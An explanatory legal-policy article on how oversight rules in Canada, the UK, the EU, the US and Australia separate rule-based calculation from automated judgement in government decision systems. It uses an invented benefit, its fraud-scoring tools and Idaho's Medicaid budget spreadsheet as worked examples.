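# Telling rule-based calculation from automated judgement in government decision systems

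## What the distinction is and why oversight rules use it

Governments use software to calculate taxes and benefits, check applications, select claims for investigation and advise officials on decisions. Lawyers call such software an automated decision system when it makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. Since the late 2010s, some governments have placed these systems under oversight rules, which impose duties such as impact assessment, notice, explanation, testing and public registration. Some of these rules cover systems that assist or replace an official's judgement but exclude those that only carry out a calculation the law already defines. A department that has a system, or wants to buy one, must therefore work out whether the exclusion applies.

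Whether a system counts as automated judgement affects how much work a department must do. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department with a covered system must complete an impact assessment, which places the system at one of four levels, and publish the result before the system goes live. It must also test the data and the underlying model for unintended bias, consult its lawyers, tell people how they can challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system performs. From the second level up, the department must also have outside experts review the system and give public notice that a system is involved in the decision. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. None of these duties apply to a system outside the directive, although the department must still follow the ordinary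 rules on privacy and security.

### An invented benefit

A hypothetical benefit pays 600 a month, less 40% of the claimant's monthly income above 1,000. The claimant must be 18 or over and must not be "living as a couple". The department may accept a late claim "for good reason". Its software also flags some claims, and staff check those claimants for fraud.

For incomes above 1,000 the formula is:

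award = 600 − 0.40 × (income − 1,000)

A claimant with an income of 1,000 or less receives the full 600. A claimant with an income of 1,500 is 500 over the threshold, so the payment falls by 40% of that, or 200, to 400. At an income of 2,500, the reduction reaches 600 and the claimant receives nothing.

### The terms

An *administrative decision* is one that an official makes under a legal power and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. Awarding a claimant 400 a month is an administrative decision, and so is refusing the claim. The category is wider than many officials expect. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also includes launching an investigation into a person's conduct.

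A *calculation* is a step whose result follows from the law's own criteria and established facts, with nothing left to weigh. Subtracting 200 from 600 is a calculation. So is comparing a date of birth with the age limit of 18, though few people would call that mathematics. The facts must be established because the formula gives the right award only if 1,500 is the right income. Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare debts went wrong over income figures.

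*Judgement* means weighing evidence or circumstances to reach a result that the rules do not fix in advance. Legislation can call for it through an *evaluative test*, a condition that someone has to assess. "Living as a couple" is such a test: if two friends share a flat, a car and most of their meals but keep separate bank accounts, two careful officials could disagree about them. Legislation can also call for judgement by granting a *discretion*, a power to choose between lawful outcomes. The word "may" in the rule on late claims does this, since an official can lawfully accept or refuse the claim of someone who spent the claim period in hospital. (That rule in fact holds both, because "good reason" is itself an evaluative test.)

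The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, uses "discretion" to cover both the choice of what to do and the judgement of whether a legal condition is met. Its signs of discretion include the word "may", a range of options, a standard such as "fit and proper person", and a requirement that the decision-maker be satisfied of something. According to the Ombudsman, the decision-maker in each case settles how much weight each factor deserves, so the facts alone do not determine the result. German law separates the two. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, permits a fully automatic decision only where a legal provision allows it and where there is neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), which is roughly the official's room to judge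 whether a legal condition is met. Separating them helps when checking a statute for both, because a search for "may" will find the rule on late claims but miss the judgement needed to apply "living as a couple".

Two further terms describe the technology. A *rule-based system* follows decision rules that people wrote, while a *learned model* derives its rules from past cases. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) gives an example of each. A rule-based system reads an applicant's age from identity documents and approves a payment if the applicant is over 18. A learned model uses earlier applications to infer whether a new one is for a "charitable purpose". The examples are clear but slightly misleading, because they differ in both the technology and the kind of test. The first uses hand-written rules for a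 calculation, and the second uses machine learning for an evaluative test, but these pairings aren't necessary. A rule-based system can also apply an evaluative test, such as whether two people are a couple. A programmer could write one line that treats any two adults at the same address for six months as a couple.

A *risk indicator* is a characteristic that a department treats as a sign of possible fraud or error when it selects people for checks. A recent change of bank account might be one. *Decision support* is output that goes to an official who formally makes the decision. It can be a flag that a caseworker sees beside a claim, a score, a summary of the file, a recommended outcome or a set of matched records from another agency. The Canadian directive covers decision support as well as full automation, so an official's signature does not by itself exempt a system.

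### Why leave calculations out

A 2018 New York City law set up a task force to recommend how the city should manage automated decision systems. It defined these as computerised algorithms that agencies use to make decisions or help make them, with no exclusion for simple calculations. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) reported that, read literally, this definition might cover an employee's use of a spreadsheet formula to add up figures, just as it would cover sophisticated predictive models. Some members thought such a broad definition would draw attention away from the systems the law was meant for and make the recommendations impossible to carry out. Others preferred to keep it broad because they feared a narrower one would miss relevant systems. After months of discussion, the members had not agreed on another definition, and they turned to ranking systems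 by priority instead.

Most automated decision-making in the Australian federal government runs on relatively simple rule-based systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department, which also counted 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automation. If routine systems such as payroll, tax assessment and age checks each needed an impact assessment and bias test, reviewers would spend most of their time on systems that only do arithmetic. In *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, Richardson (2022) argues for a deliberately broad definition but still supports exemptions, because most modern government software relies on algorithms or statistical techniques of some sort. Exemptions also answer the complaint that a law of this kind is vague or overbroad.

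Some of the safeguards would achieve nothing for a true calculation. The Attorney-General's Department considers a rule under which a computer may grant claims but must refer every likely refusal to a human. The department notes that where the law leaves no discretion, referral adds cost and delay without changing the outcome. For example, a 17-year-old who applies for the invented benefit would still be refused, but after a longer wait.

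The second reason, which is the better guide in hard cases, is that people can check the answer to a calculation against the law. Anyone with the text of the rule and a payslip for 1,500 can work out that the award is 400. If the system pays 380, the claimant can show the mistake to a tribunal without seeing the code. People cannot check a finding of "living as a couple" in the same way. Someone who disputes that finding needs to know which facts counted against them and how heavily, and an auditor needs to know whether the system treats similar households alike. Duties of explanation and testing provide this information, which is not in the text of the law. A calculation can still be wrong for years if nobody checks it, and the Attorney-General's Department lists coding errors, from typing slips to faulty logic, among the risks of automation.

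The distinction predates the oversight rules. In 2004 Australia's Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on administrative law, concluded that systems that make decisions themselves are generally suitable only for decisions that involve no discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman repeats this advice and the reason for it, which is that a program that applies one fixed answer to every case can fetter a discretion, meaning that it unlawfully treats a discretionary matter as if a rule had already settled it.

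### A spreadsheet that needed oversight

An exclusion for calculations is hard to apply because nearly everything a computer does looks like a calculation internally. Eppink (2023), in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, gave a US Senate committee an example from Idaho. The state pays for home support for people with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Once a year, an assessor completed two questionnaires about each person and entered the results in a file, which produced a budget, the presumed maximum that the person could spend on support that year. In 2012 many budgets fell sharply. One man's fell from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor noted that he would lose skills and independence if his services were reduced. When Eppink asked how the state had arrived at the figures, its lawyers replied that the method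 was a trade secret.

A court order revealed that the method was a set of formulas in the hidden cells of what Eppink calls a "fairly basic" Excel spreadsheet. A state employee had chosen the formulas with the help of statistical software, which predicted each person's future spending from assessment results and past spending. Eppink represented the claimants and is not a neutral source, but the main findings are the court's. The formulas would never produce an adequate budget for about 15% of people. When state staff reviewed the automated budgets, they raised more than 60% of them. The court held that the formulas were so unreliable that they arbitrarily deprived people of their budgets, violating the constitutional guarantee of due process.

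Every operation in that spreadsheet was arithmetic, so a clerk with a pencil could have reproduced the number. But that would not have shown the number was right. According to Eppink, the department wrote the formulas itself, so there was no statutory figure to check the result against. The employee who picked the formulas had made a judgement about how much support people need, and the spreadsheet applied that judgement to everyone. The basic worry about the exclusion is that a simple system can still embody a choice that reasonable people would contest.

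### Simple or complex is a different question

Whether a system's output counts as calculation or judgement depends on where the answer comes from, which varies independently of how complex the technology is. A department therefore cannot classify a system by how advanced it is.

| | The law fixes the answer (calculation) | Someone has to weigh or choose (judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | A check that a claimant is 18 or over | Idaho's budget spreadsheet |
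| Complex technology | A tax program that applies thousands of statutory rates and thresholds | A learned model that infers whether a payment has a "charitable purpose" |

Officials are most likely to misclassify systems in the top right and bottom left cells. The tax program may be enormous and hard to maintain, and it needs thorough testing, but it involves no automated judgement if the statute fixes every rate and threshold. The spreadsheet involves a great deal of judgement, even though it fits on one screen.

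People who have worked on these rules tend to agree that coverage should depend on how a system is used rather than on its technology. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies's staff paper for consultation, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, describes the Canadian directive as aimed at a type of decision "regardless of the choice of technology". MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes Meredith Whittaker, a member of the New York task force and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, who argued that the context and purpose of use should guide coverage, and that this would bring in spreadsheets. Advocates of a broad definition could still accept some exclusions by type. Recommendations to the task force, published on the website of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, give "short-lived Microsoft Excel formulae"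 as an example of what a city might leave out, provided that agencies publicly list the excluded systems and explain each exclusion. That condition matters because Idaho's formulas were also Excel formulae, and it would have been hard to explain publicly why they needed no oversight.

Richardson tests the point on two products that every government owns, email spam filters and accounting software. The spam filter is technically more suspect because it estimates the probability that a message is junk and sorts messages accordingly, but Richardson would exempt it because no agency uses it to make decisions about the public. Richardson rejects a blanket exemption for accounting software. A payroll module that pays salaries at agreed rates only does arithmetic, but the same package may also sort and compare staff in ways that inform layoffs, schedules and the award of contracts. Exempting the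 whole product because of its payroll function would exempt those uses too. Richardson also argues that blanket exemptions give developers a reason to build systems in whatever form escapes scrutiny. If spreadsheets were exempt, a supplier could deliver its fraud scores in a spreadsheet.

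## Choosing the legal test that applies

Whether an oversight rule covers a system depends on how the rule is worded. Canada's directive and a recent UK bill define the systems they cover by function, and apply to those that assist or replace a person's judgement. The EU AI Act and the US government's memorandum on federal AI define them by technique, and apply to software that counts as artificial intelligence. Australia's new privacy duty defines them by effect, and applies to any computer program that plays a large enough part in a decision that matters to someone. A department may therefore have to complete an impact assessment even if it is right that its system "isn't AI".

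The practical first step is to list the rules that bind the department, because several may apply to the same system and each must be assessed separately. Limits on whether a computer may decide alone, such as section 35a of the German act, are separate from oversight rules and can apply to a system that no oversight rule covers.

Four parts of the invented benefit's software can serve as test cases:

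- The **age check** compares a date of birth with the limit of 18 and refuses anyone younger.
- The **benefit formula** works out the award from the claimant's income and pays it.
- The **hand-written fraud profile** is a points table that the fraud team drew up from experience. A change of bank account in the past 60 days earns 3 points, a change of address in the same period 2, and self-employment 2. The program refers any claim with 5 points or more to an investigator. A claimant who has just moved house and switched banks scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the program refers the claim.
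- The **learned score** comes from a model trained on past investigations. It estimates the probability that a claim is fraudulent, and the program refers any claim above 70%.

### Canada: assisting or replacing judgement

The Government of Canada's scope guide sets out five conditions, and a system must meet all of them before the directive applies.

1. A department uses the system. About 97 federal institutions count as departments.
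2. The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
3. It makes or supports an administrative decision, at any point in the process.
4. It replaces or assists judgement.
5. It is in production, so that its output affects real clients.

Only the fourth condition concerns the line between calculation and judgement, but the others can settle a case first. The directive doesn't cover a fraud model at the Canada Revenue Agency, whatever the model does, because the statute that created the agency puts it outside the directive. The date also matters, so a fraud profile from 2017 is outside the directive while the department only maintains it. It becomes a new system if the department starts using it on a different group of claimants or for another service. Security patches don't make a system new, and neither does retraining a model if its analytical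 capabilities stay much the same. A small pilot counts as production if its results feed into decisions about actual people.

The guide's test for the fourth condition is whether the system assists or replaces "human judgment, discretion or critical thought". The guide also lists examples that meet the condition and examples that don't, which are more useful when paired.

| Inside the directive | Outside the directive |
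|---|---|
| Sorting applications by complexity, on criteria the machine defined | Sorting applications by legislated rules such as age and province of residence |
| Estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent | Working out a cost from published prices and formulas |
| Matching records from several sources and showing them to an officer | Checking that someone has filled in every mandatory field |
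| Summarising a client's information for an officer who decides eligibility | Summarising an unclassified news article for colleagues |
| A chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |

The examples in the first pair perform the same task and differ only in the source of the criteria. In the last two pairs the technology is the same, and the right-hand example is excluded because it involves no administrative decision (the third condition). An official who wants to rely on a right-hand example should check which condition it fails. For example, the news summary is not a precedent for summarising a claimant's file.

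Deciding that "J. Smith, 14 Mill Road" and "Jon Smyth, 14a Mill Rd" are the same person takes some judgement, although people may think of record matching as clerical work. An officer who sees the two records joined will probably assume they refer to the same person.

#### Criteria from the law and criteria from experience

Two lines of the guide are hard to reconcile. Systems are out of scope if they "implement straightforward criteria as defined in laws or regulations", but may be in scope if they rely on criteria "developed by humans using their experience, judgment, discretion and critical thought". Legislators presumably used judgement too when they chose 18 as the age limit. Read literally, the second line covers every rule written by humans, so the exclusion would never apply.

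The second line is best read as referring to criteria that a department or its supplier developed. A claimant can look up the criteria in an Act, but people outside the fraud team may not have seen the 3 points for a new bank account. The guide's examples support this reading. The age limit is outside only when it is "a clear requirement under the regulation", and the sorting rules are outside only if they come from legislation and require no judgement to interpret.

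On that reading, a criterion stays outside the directive only if it comes from legislation and someone can apply it without judgement. The age limit meets both conditions. "Living as a couple" comes from legislation but requires judgement to apply. Code that treats two adults at one address as a couple doesn't change that, because it replaces the judgement the law called for. The 60-day rule in the fraud profile is clear, but it fails the first condition because the fraud team devised it. A threshold in an internal manual fails for the same reason, however long staff have followed it.

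The two checks also cover sorting by criteria that staff wrote themselves, which neither list mentions. The lists place sorting by machine-defined criteria inside and sorting by legislated criteria outside. Staff-written criteria come from the department's own experience, so sorting by them belongs inside.

One exclusion is loosely worded. It covers systems that "automate calculations" without mentioning legislation, so a department could argue that the fraud profile is excluded because adding 3 and 2 is a calculation. That argument fails because the guide expressly applies the directive to any system that generates "an assessment, score or classification about the client". The argument would be a little stronger for a budget formula like Idaho's, if the department had published it, because costs worked out from published prices and formulas are excluded. But Idaho's formula estimated how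 much support a person needed, which is an assessment of the client, and the specific example should prevail over the general phrase.

A department that cannot meet a particular duty can ask the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception to it, giving reasons. This is more honest than stretching the meaning of "calculation", and the department's other duties still apply.

### The UK bill: "merely", "manually" and "fully understood"

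Clause 2(4) of the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* shows how a legislator might put a similar exclusion into a statute, but no authority has to obey it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced the bill in the House of Lords in September 2024 as a private member's bill, so it did not come from the government. UK Parliament's page for the bill, last updated on 5 May 2026, lists it under the 2024–26 session and still describes it as a bill. A private member's bill lapses if it hasn't become law when the session ends.

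As introduced, the bill defined an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers". Clause 2(4) excluded systems that "merely calculate and implement formulas, including taxation and budgetary allocation", but only "insofar as they automate a process of calculation" that people would otherwise carry out "manually" and that would be "fully understood". Each of these terms needs interpretation.

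"Merely" suggests that the exclusion covers only systems that do nothing but calculate. Software that works out an award and also flags unusual claims would then lose the exclusion entirely. "Insofar as" suggests that the exclusion can cover just part of a system. On that reading, the benefit formula would be excluded and the fraud profile assessed separately, even though both run in the same program. The second reading makes more sense of the clause as a whole, because "insofar as" would otherwise add little. A cautious authority would still avoid relying on that reading for software whose parts it cannot separate.

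**"Manually"** could mean that clerks would do the calculation if the computer were switched off, or only that they could. The benefit formula passes either way. A tax program with thousands of rates passes the looser version, though no office would now attempt the work by hand. A new benefit whose awards are recalculated every night from employers' payroll data might fail the stricter version, even if the law fixed every figure, because nobody would have designed such a scheme for clerks. That result would be odd, which favours the looser version. But the looser version lets in almost anything, since a person could also work through a small statistical model by hand, given enough time.

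The exclusion therefore depends mainly on the phrase "fully understood", but the clause doesn't specify who must understand the process or how much of it. If an official only needs to follow the arithmetic, Idaho's budget spreadsheet would probably fall outside the bill, since it applied formulas, a clerk could have done the sums, and the clause lists "budgetary allocation" as an example. If someone must also understand why each figure is what it is, the bill covers the spreadsheet, because claimants could not find that out without a court order.

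Clause 8 would have forbidden public authorities to use systems that were hard to assess because of contractual terms, technical measures or intellectual property claims. Idaho's lawyers raised such an obstacle when they called the method a trade secret. But clause 8 would have applied only to systems within the bill, so a broad reading of clause 2(4) would have removed this protection, along with the impact assessment, the public record and the duty to explain decisions.

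Clause 2(4) also lacks the Canadian guide's most important limit, that the formula must come from legislation. The fraud team's points table is a formula too, and staff could add up the points by hand. The best argument for keeping the table in scope is that a program which refers people for investigation does more than "merely calculate", and that nobody fully understands a weight of 3 without knowing why it isn't 1. That argument should succeed, but an authority that wanted the table excluded would have some grounds to argue against it.

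### The EU and the United States: is it AI?

The EU AI Act uses a different test. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The ability to infer separates AI from ordinary software. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined solely by people to carry out operations automatically.

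The age check and the benefit formula are clearly outside. The hand-written fraud profile is too, because staff chose every indicator, every weight and the threshold of 5. The learned score is inside if an ordinary machine-learning model produces it. Neither the importance of the decision nor the amount of judgement in the points table affects these answers.

The shorthand "hand-written rules" is slightly unsafe, though, because under recital 12 a system can infer by reasoning from encoded knowledge as well as by learning from data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which encoded doctors' knowledge and drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. These systems count as AI even though people wrote the knowledge down. A large engine that reasons through hundreds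 of encoded provisions of benefits law resembles them much more than a points table that adds up three numbers does. A department that runs such an engine should get legal advice before it relies on recital 12.

The Commission's guidelines also exclude some simple techniques from the definition, including basic data processing, such as sorting and filtering a database, and very simple predictions, such as a forecast based on a historical average. Another passage excludes certain systems for mathematical optimisation and mentions linear and logistic regression among the established methods. Regression is a standard statistical way to set the weights in a score, and many fraud scores use it, so the passage leaves doubt about whether these scores are AI. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the definition.

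The Act's main duties apply to an AI system only if its use is high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes public authorities' use of AI to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as benefits, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

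US federal agencies work under Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's office that oversees how agencies are run. The memorandum takes its definition of AI from a 2018 defence statute. That definition is broad and rather loose, covering systems that learn from data and any set of techniques designed to approximate "a cognitive task", which might describe a lot of office software. The memorandum narrows it by excluding systems whose behaviour depends only on human-defined rules.

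The American answers match the European ones so far, but they differ on simple models. Under the memorandum, no system is too simple to count as AI, whatever the type of model or the number of parameters. A regression-based fraud score therefore counts as AI under the American test, though its status under the European one is doubtful. The formulas in Idaho's spreadsheet would probably also have counted if a federal agency had used them, because statistical software had fitted them to past spending.

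As in the EU, the heavier duties apply only if the AI meets a second condition. It must be "high-impact", meaning roughly that its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. A score that an investigator glances at among twenty other documents may come from AI and still not be high-impact.

### Australia: any program with enough effect

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe some of their automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty binds federal agencies, businesses with an annual turnover above 3 million Australian dollars, and some others. The regulator is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) sets out three conditions:

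- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, for better or worse.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

"Computer program" has its ordinary meaning here, which includes pre-programmed rules and word processors as well as machine learning. There is no separate exclusion for calculations, and the test does not depend on whether the program exercises judgement. Under the OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025), the duty applies to decisions made from 10 December 2026 onwards, even if the organisation set up the program long before. A profile from 2017 that would be exempt from Canada's directive has no such exemption in Australia.

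Most programs that fall outside the test do so because what they do is not "substantially and directly related" to making a decision. According to the explanatory memorandum to the amending Act, a program's contribution is substantial if it is a key factor in facilitating a human's decision, and direct if it has a direct connection with making the decision. The OAIC gives two Excel formulas as examples. One scores callers to a domestic violence hotline, and staff rely on the score to decide whose call to take first. That formula meets both conditions. The other turns a date of birth into an age in years, which may be directly related to a decision but is not substantially related. The explanatory memorandum draws the same contrast between a spreadsheet that calculates a sum and one that generates a score about a person.

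Australia's duty can cover calculations, although these examples resemble the familiar line between calculation and judgement. The phrase applies only where the program helps with a decision. The duty separately covers a program that makes the decision, regardless of the size of its contribution. If the age check shows "17" on an official's screen and the official refuses the claim, the program has only worked out an age. But if the program does the same arithmetic and refuses the claim itself, it has made a decision about a statutory benefit, and the agency must disclose it. On the same reasoning, the duty covers the benefit formula if the program sets and pays the award without an official.

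After consultation, the OAIC announced its final guidance on 30 September 2026 in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* reports that the guidance counts rule-based software, automated workflows and spreadsheets with automated formulas as computer programs. The law firm also advises that the duty still applies when a person signs the decision but relies heavily on the system's recommendation, ranking or assessment. Relevant factors include how much the person relies on the output, whether staff can override it, and how closely the program is built into the process.

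Fraud checks raise a further difficulty because the decision to investigate someone comes before any decision about their benefit. If a referral stops the claimant's payments, or the investigator treats the score as a strong reason to refuse, the connection with a significant decision is clear. If a referral leads to a quick check of a bank statement and the payment arrives on time, an agency could reasonably argue that nothing significant has happened. It would have to base that argument on its actual practice. In doubtful cases, disclosure is more defensible because it takes so little effort.

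The duty takes little work to meet. A privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information that the computer programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they substantially help with. The organisation doesn't have to notify the people affected, explain an individual result or offer a way to contest it. Western Australia's privacy law goes further. Since 1 July 2026, the bodies it regulates have had to notify people about significant automated decisions, explain on request how the automation works, and let people ask for human intervention.

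The Law Council of Australia's *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) criticises the duty on two grounds. First, the Council calls "substantially and directly related" a "high and narrow" test that will be hard to apply, and it fears that organisations will avoid the duty by adding a nominal human check to a system that in practice makes the decision. Second, it expects organisations that do comply to publish a bland statement that a computer may help to process applications. The second criticism seems more serious. The final guidance appears to answer the first, at least on paper, but a generic statement could satisfy the wording of the duty without telling a claimant anything useful.

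Past practice gives some support to the Law Council's worry. An October 2025 OAIC review covered 23 federal agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. Only four (17%) disclosed automated decision-making in the operational information that freedom of information law already requires them to publish. Another two were probably using it without saying so. The OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 17 were using it. The Law Council described those 17 as agencies that had not disclosed their use, which is more damning than the OAIC's finding. The OAIC recommended that agencies publish the types of automation they use, "from simple calculators to machine learning". An agency that concludes that its age calculator is outside the privacy duty may therefore still want to list it elsewhere.

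### Four systems under five tests

The table assumes that the system is new and in live use, and that the rule binds the department. Under the two AI tests, "In" means only that the system counts as AI. The heavier duties depend on how the department uses the system.

| | Canada: function | UK bill: function | EU AI Act: technique | OMB memorandum: technique | Australia: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
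| Age check | Out | Out | Out | Out | In if the program refuses the claim itself; out if it only shows an official the age |
| Benefit formula | Out | Out | Out | Out | In if the program sets the award itself |
| Hand-written fraud profile | In | Probably in, but arguable | Out | Out | In if it is a key factor in a significant decision |
| Learned fraud score | In | In | In, with doubt over simple regression | In | In if it is a key factor in a significant decision |

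The tests disagree most about the two fraud systems. Either system might refer a claimant who has moved house and switched banks, for much the same reasons, and the claimant would have the same interest in knowing why. The Canadian test covers both systems because each stands in for an official's sense of which claims look suspicious. The AI tests cover only the learned score. One reason to treat the systems differently is that a learned model can pick up patterns that its makers never noticed and staff may be unable to explain, whereas the fraud team can be asked why a new bank account is worth 3 points. But the team may not have a good answer, and nobody may have compared the points with the results of past investigations. A rule meant to reveal hidden judgement should therefore cover systems according to their function, whether or not they use AI.

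Australia differs from the others on the first two rows because its duty has a different purpose. Canada excludes the age check so that departments do not have to complete an impact assessment from which they would learn nothing. In Australia, an agency only has to add a line about the check to its privacy policy, which takes a few minutes and tells people that a computer can refuse them without anyone looking at the claim. A duty that small can reasonably cover a broad range of systems. Whether one rule covers a system is therefore poor evidence of whether another does. For example, an Australian agency can disclose its benefit formula without admitting that the formula involves judgement.

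A system's legal classification can also change when its software doesn't. Suppose the fraud team asks an analyst to improve the points table, and the analyst fits the weights to last year's investigations. The 3, 2 and 2 become 2.7, 2.1 and 0.4, and someone types the new figures into the same table. The software still adds up three numbers. Canada's rules already covered the profile, so the change makes no difference there. Under the OMB memorandum, the profile has probably become AI, because people no longer defined all of its rules. Its status under the EU Act is now uncertain, because it is unclear how the Act treats regression. An auditor who looks only at the code will see three constants and can't tell which legal tests the system meets, so the department needs to record where each weight came from.

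## Splitting the decision into steps and finding the discretion

One program can check a claimant's age, match two records, infer that two people are a couple and work out a payment. The age check and the payment are calculations, but the match and the inference involve judgement. Calling the whole program a calculator hides the inference about the couple, while calling it all automated judgement leads to testing simple arithmetic for bias. It is better to classify each step separately. A step is any point at which the program settles something that it relies on later, such as "the claimant is an adult" or "income is 1,500".

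Steps are easy to overlook because the law often doesn't treat them as decisions. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Australian courts generally read "decision" in a central statute on judicial review to mean a final or operative outcome. An earlier conclusion, such as a finding that the claimant has a partner, usually doesn't count, even though it can settle the whole claim. The department accepts that some automated steps affect the outcome so much that they may need the same safeguards as the final decision.

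A single judgement step can bring a whole system under Canada's directive, no matter how many of the other steps are calculations. Splitting the decision into steps is still useful because the department then knows which step needs the bias testing and the fuller explanation.

### Listing the steps

The procedure needs the legislation, the program's specification and someone who can explain each of them.

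1. List everything the program settles on the way to its result. It helps to start from a finished case and work backwards, asking what the program had to settle before it could pay 400. Any field that the program fills in for itself, such as a couple marker set to "yes", belongs on the list.
2. Write beside each step the exact provision that governs it, down to the subsection. The name of the Act is not enough.
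3. Mark each step as a fixed criterion, an evaluative test, a discretion or a step with no legal source.
4. Read the legislation from the beginning and look for conditions and powers that no step in the program handles.

People tend to skip the last instruction, but it can reveal the most serious problem. Suppose the developer of the invented benefit's software coded the claim deadline and nothing else about timing. The program would refuse every late claim, and a list drawn from the code would show one fixed criterion, whether the claim arrived in time. Someone would have to read the legislation to notice that the department's discretion to accept a late claim was missing.

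Many steps with no legal source are harmless, such as the order in which the program prints letters. But if a different answer at a step could change what the claimant receives or whether anyone investigates them, that step contains a judgement by whoever designed it. Finding a legal source doesn't always settle whether a step involves judgement, because legislation can adopt a formula in place of professional judgement, as Australia has done in aged care.

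### Reading a provision for judgement

A legal rule usually has a condition and a consequence, and either can call for judgement. "Must" and "may" concern only the consequence. Four rules that might appear in a benefits statute show the combinations:

- "The department must refuse a claimant under 18." Nobody has anything to weigh.
- "The department must refuse a claimant who is living as a couple." The official has no choice about the refusal, but someone has to weigh the evidence about the household first.
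- "The department may write off an overpayment below 50." Anyone can check the amount, but the official chooses whether to write it off.
- "The department may accept a late claim for good reason." The official has to assess the reason and then choose.

A statute full of "must" can still require a great deal of judgement, and not every "may" creates a discretion over somebody's claim. The Attorney-General's Department quotes an Australian social security provision under which the head of the responsible department "may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". This discretion concerns how the department is run, not how much a claimant should receive.

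The *Instructor Guidance Note* (last updated March 2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that involve judgement. Its examples of judgement include deciding whether to grant a licence, whether someone has made reasonable efforts, and whether a course of action is in the public interest. The note is guidance for agencies that want a new law and does not state the law, but its list is useful for reading a statute.

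Two of OPC's examples are easy to miss. Deciding whether a person has "appropriate qualifications" requires someone to judge, for instance, whether a foreign diploma is good enough. This is easily mistaken for checking certificates, which would be enough only if the law listed them. The second example is deciding whether to commence an investigation, which a fraud flag influences.

A definition can turn an evaluative test into a fixed criterion, or the reverse. If the regulations for the invented benefit defined "living as a couple" as being married or in a registered partnership, a program could apply the test by checking a register. A plain word such as "income" can become evaluative if its definition includes "any other payment that the department considers reasonable to count".

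Exceptions need a separate search because drafters often put them far from the rule they qualify. Suppose a later section of the invented Act lets the department disregard income that is "exceptional". A claimant's income of 1,500 includes 300 in back pay. If the department counts the back pay, the award is 400. If it disregards the back pay, income falls to 1,200 and the award is 600 − 0.40 × 200 = 520. The formula is unchanged, but the department must first judge whether the back pay is exceptional, and that judgement changes the award by 120 a month. A program that applies the formula directly to the income on the payslip treats no income as exceptional, so the question is decided against every claimant.

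### Fettering

A program that applies predetermined criteria inflexibly, where each case should be decided on its merits, risks fettering the discretion. OPC warns that Senate committees look for this risk when they scrutinise bills that authorise automation. They also check whether the decisions are discretionary or evaluative, and whether the drafters consulted the Attorney-General's Department.

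The concern goes back to the Administrative Review Council's 2004 report, which advised against letting systems make discretionary decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman traces the first edition of its own guide, from 2007, to the report's 27 best-practice principles. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the council also found that complex and frequently amended legislation, high staff turnover and pressure of work made human error likely, and that good systems could help. But it warned that officials who rely on a system may lose the skill to decide without it. The Senate committees still often rely on the report.

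A department can have a policy without fettering its discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a British ministry had a discretion to give grants for new equipment and refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords held that the ministry could adopt such a rule, provided that it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An official applying the rule can do that, but a program can't unless its designers give applicants a way to reach someone who can depart from the rule.

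Some lawyers would go further and let a program exercise discretion if the authority has settled in advance how to use it. According to the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a draft law on administrative procedure, discretion doesn't in itself rule out full automation, particularly where the authority can fix its approach beforehand in a regulation or decree. The draft would balance this with rights to object to automation at the start and to have a person redo the decision afterwards. It was still out for consultation in April 2026, when *KI in der Verwaltung*, the response by Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) for the digital rights group epicenter.works, welcomed the idea of a legal framework.

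The Austrian safeguards address much of the objection about fettering. But even if the law permits the automation, a program that applies the authority's policy on late claims still exercises the authority's judgement, so an oversight rule for automated judgement should cover it.

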